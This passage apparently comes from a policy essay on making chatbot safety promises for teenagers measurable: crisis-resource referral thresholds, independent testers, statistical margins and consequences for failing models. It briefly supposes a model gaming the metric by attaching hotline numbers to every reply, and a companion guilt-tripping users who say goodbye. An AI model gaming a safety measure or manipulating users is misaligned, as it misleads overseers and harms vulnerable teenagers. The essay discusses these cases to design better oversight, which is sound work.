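- **Measure:** the share of replies that give a suitable crisis resource, on new prompts that psychiatrists have judged in advance to need one.
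- **Threshold:** at least 95%.
- **Tester:** a group that the company doesn't choose, using ordinary teenagers' accounts and prompts the company hasn't seen.
- **Consequence:** if a new model fails, teenagers keep the old one until the new one passes, unless the old one did worse.

The pass threshold has to allow for luck. With 1,000 varied prompts, a model whose true pass rate is slightly below 95% could score 95% or more by chance. To be reasonably confident that the true rate is at least 95%, the tester should require about 962 passes.

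A single threshold is also easy to game. ChatGPT could score 100% by adding a hotline number to every reply, even those about ADHD, and teenagers would soon stop reading it. The promise needs a second limit, such as unneeded referrals in no more than 10% of replies to prompts that the psychiatrists judged harmless. The same is true of promises about other harms. For example, a limit on guilt-tripping users who say goodbye should come with a check that the companion hasn't started ignoring goodbyes.

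OpenAI's 90-minute break reminder has a specific measure and threshold, so testers could catch the problem with it. But it has no official tester, and there is no automatic consequence if it fails. Governments could impose one themselves. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that they stop buying chatbots from companies with poor records of protecting users. A large developer would then lose substantial revenue without anyone having to prove harm in court.

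Companies that choose their own wording have a reason to keep promises vague, since a state can more easily sue over a missed figure than over a promise that a reminder "may" appear. The most precise company then looks the least reliable, because it is the only one that outsiders can show has broken a promise. A law requiring every company to publish the same few measures would remove that disadvantage.
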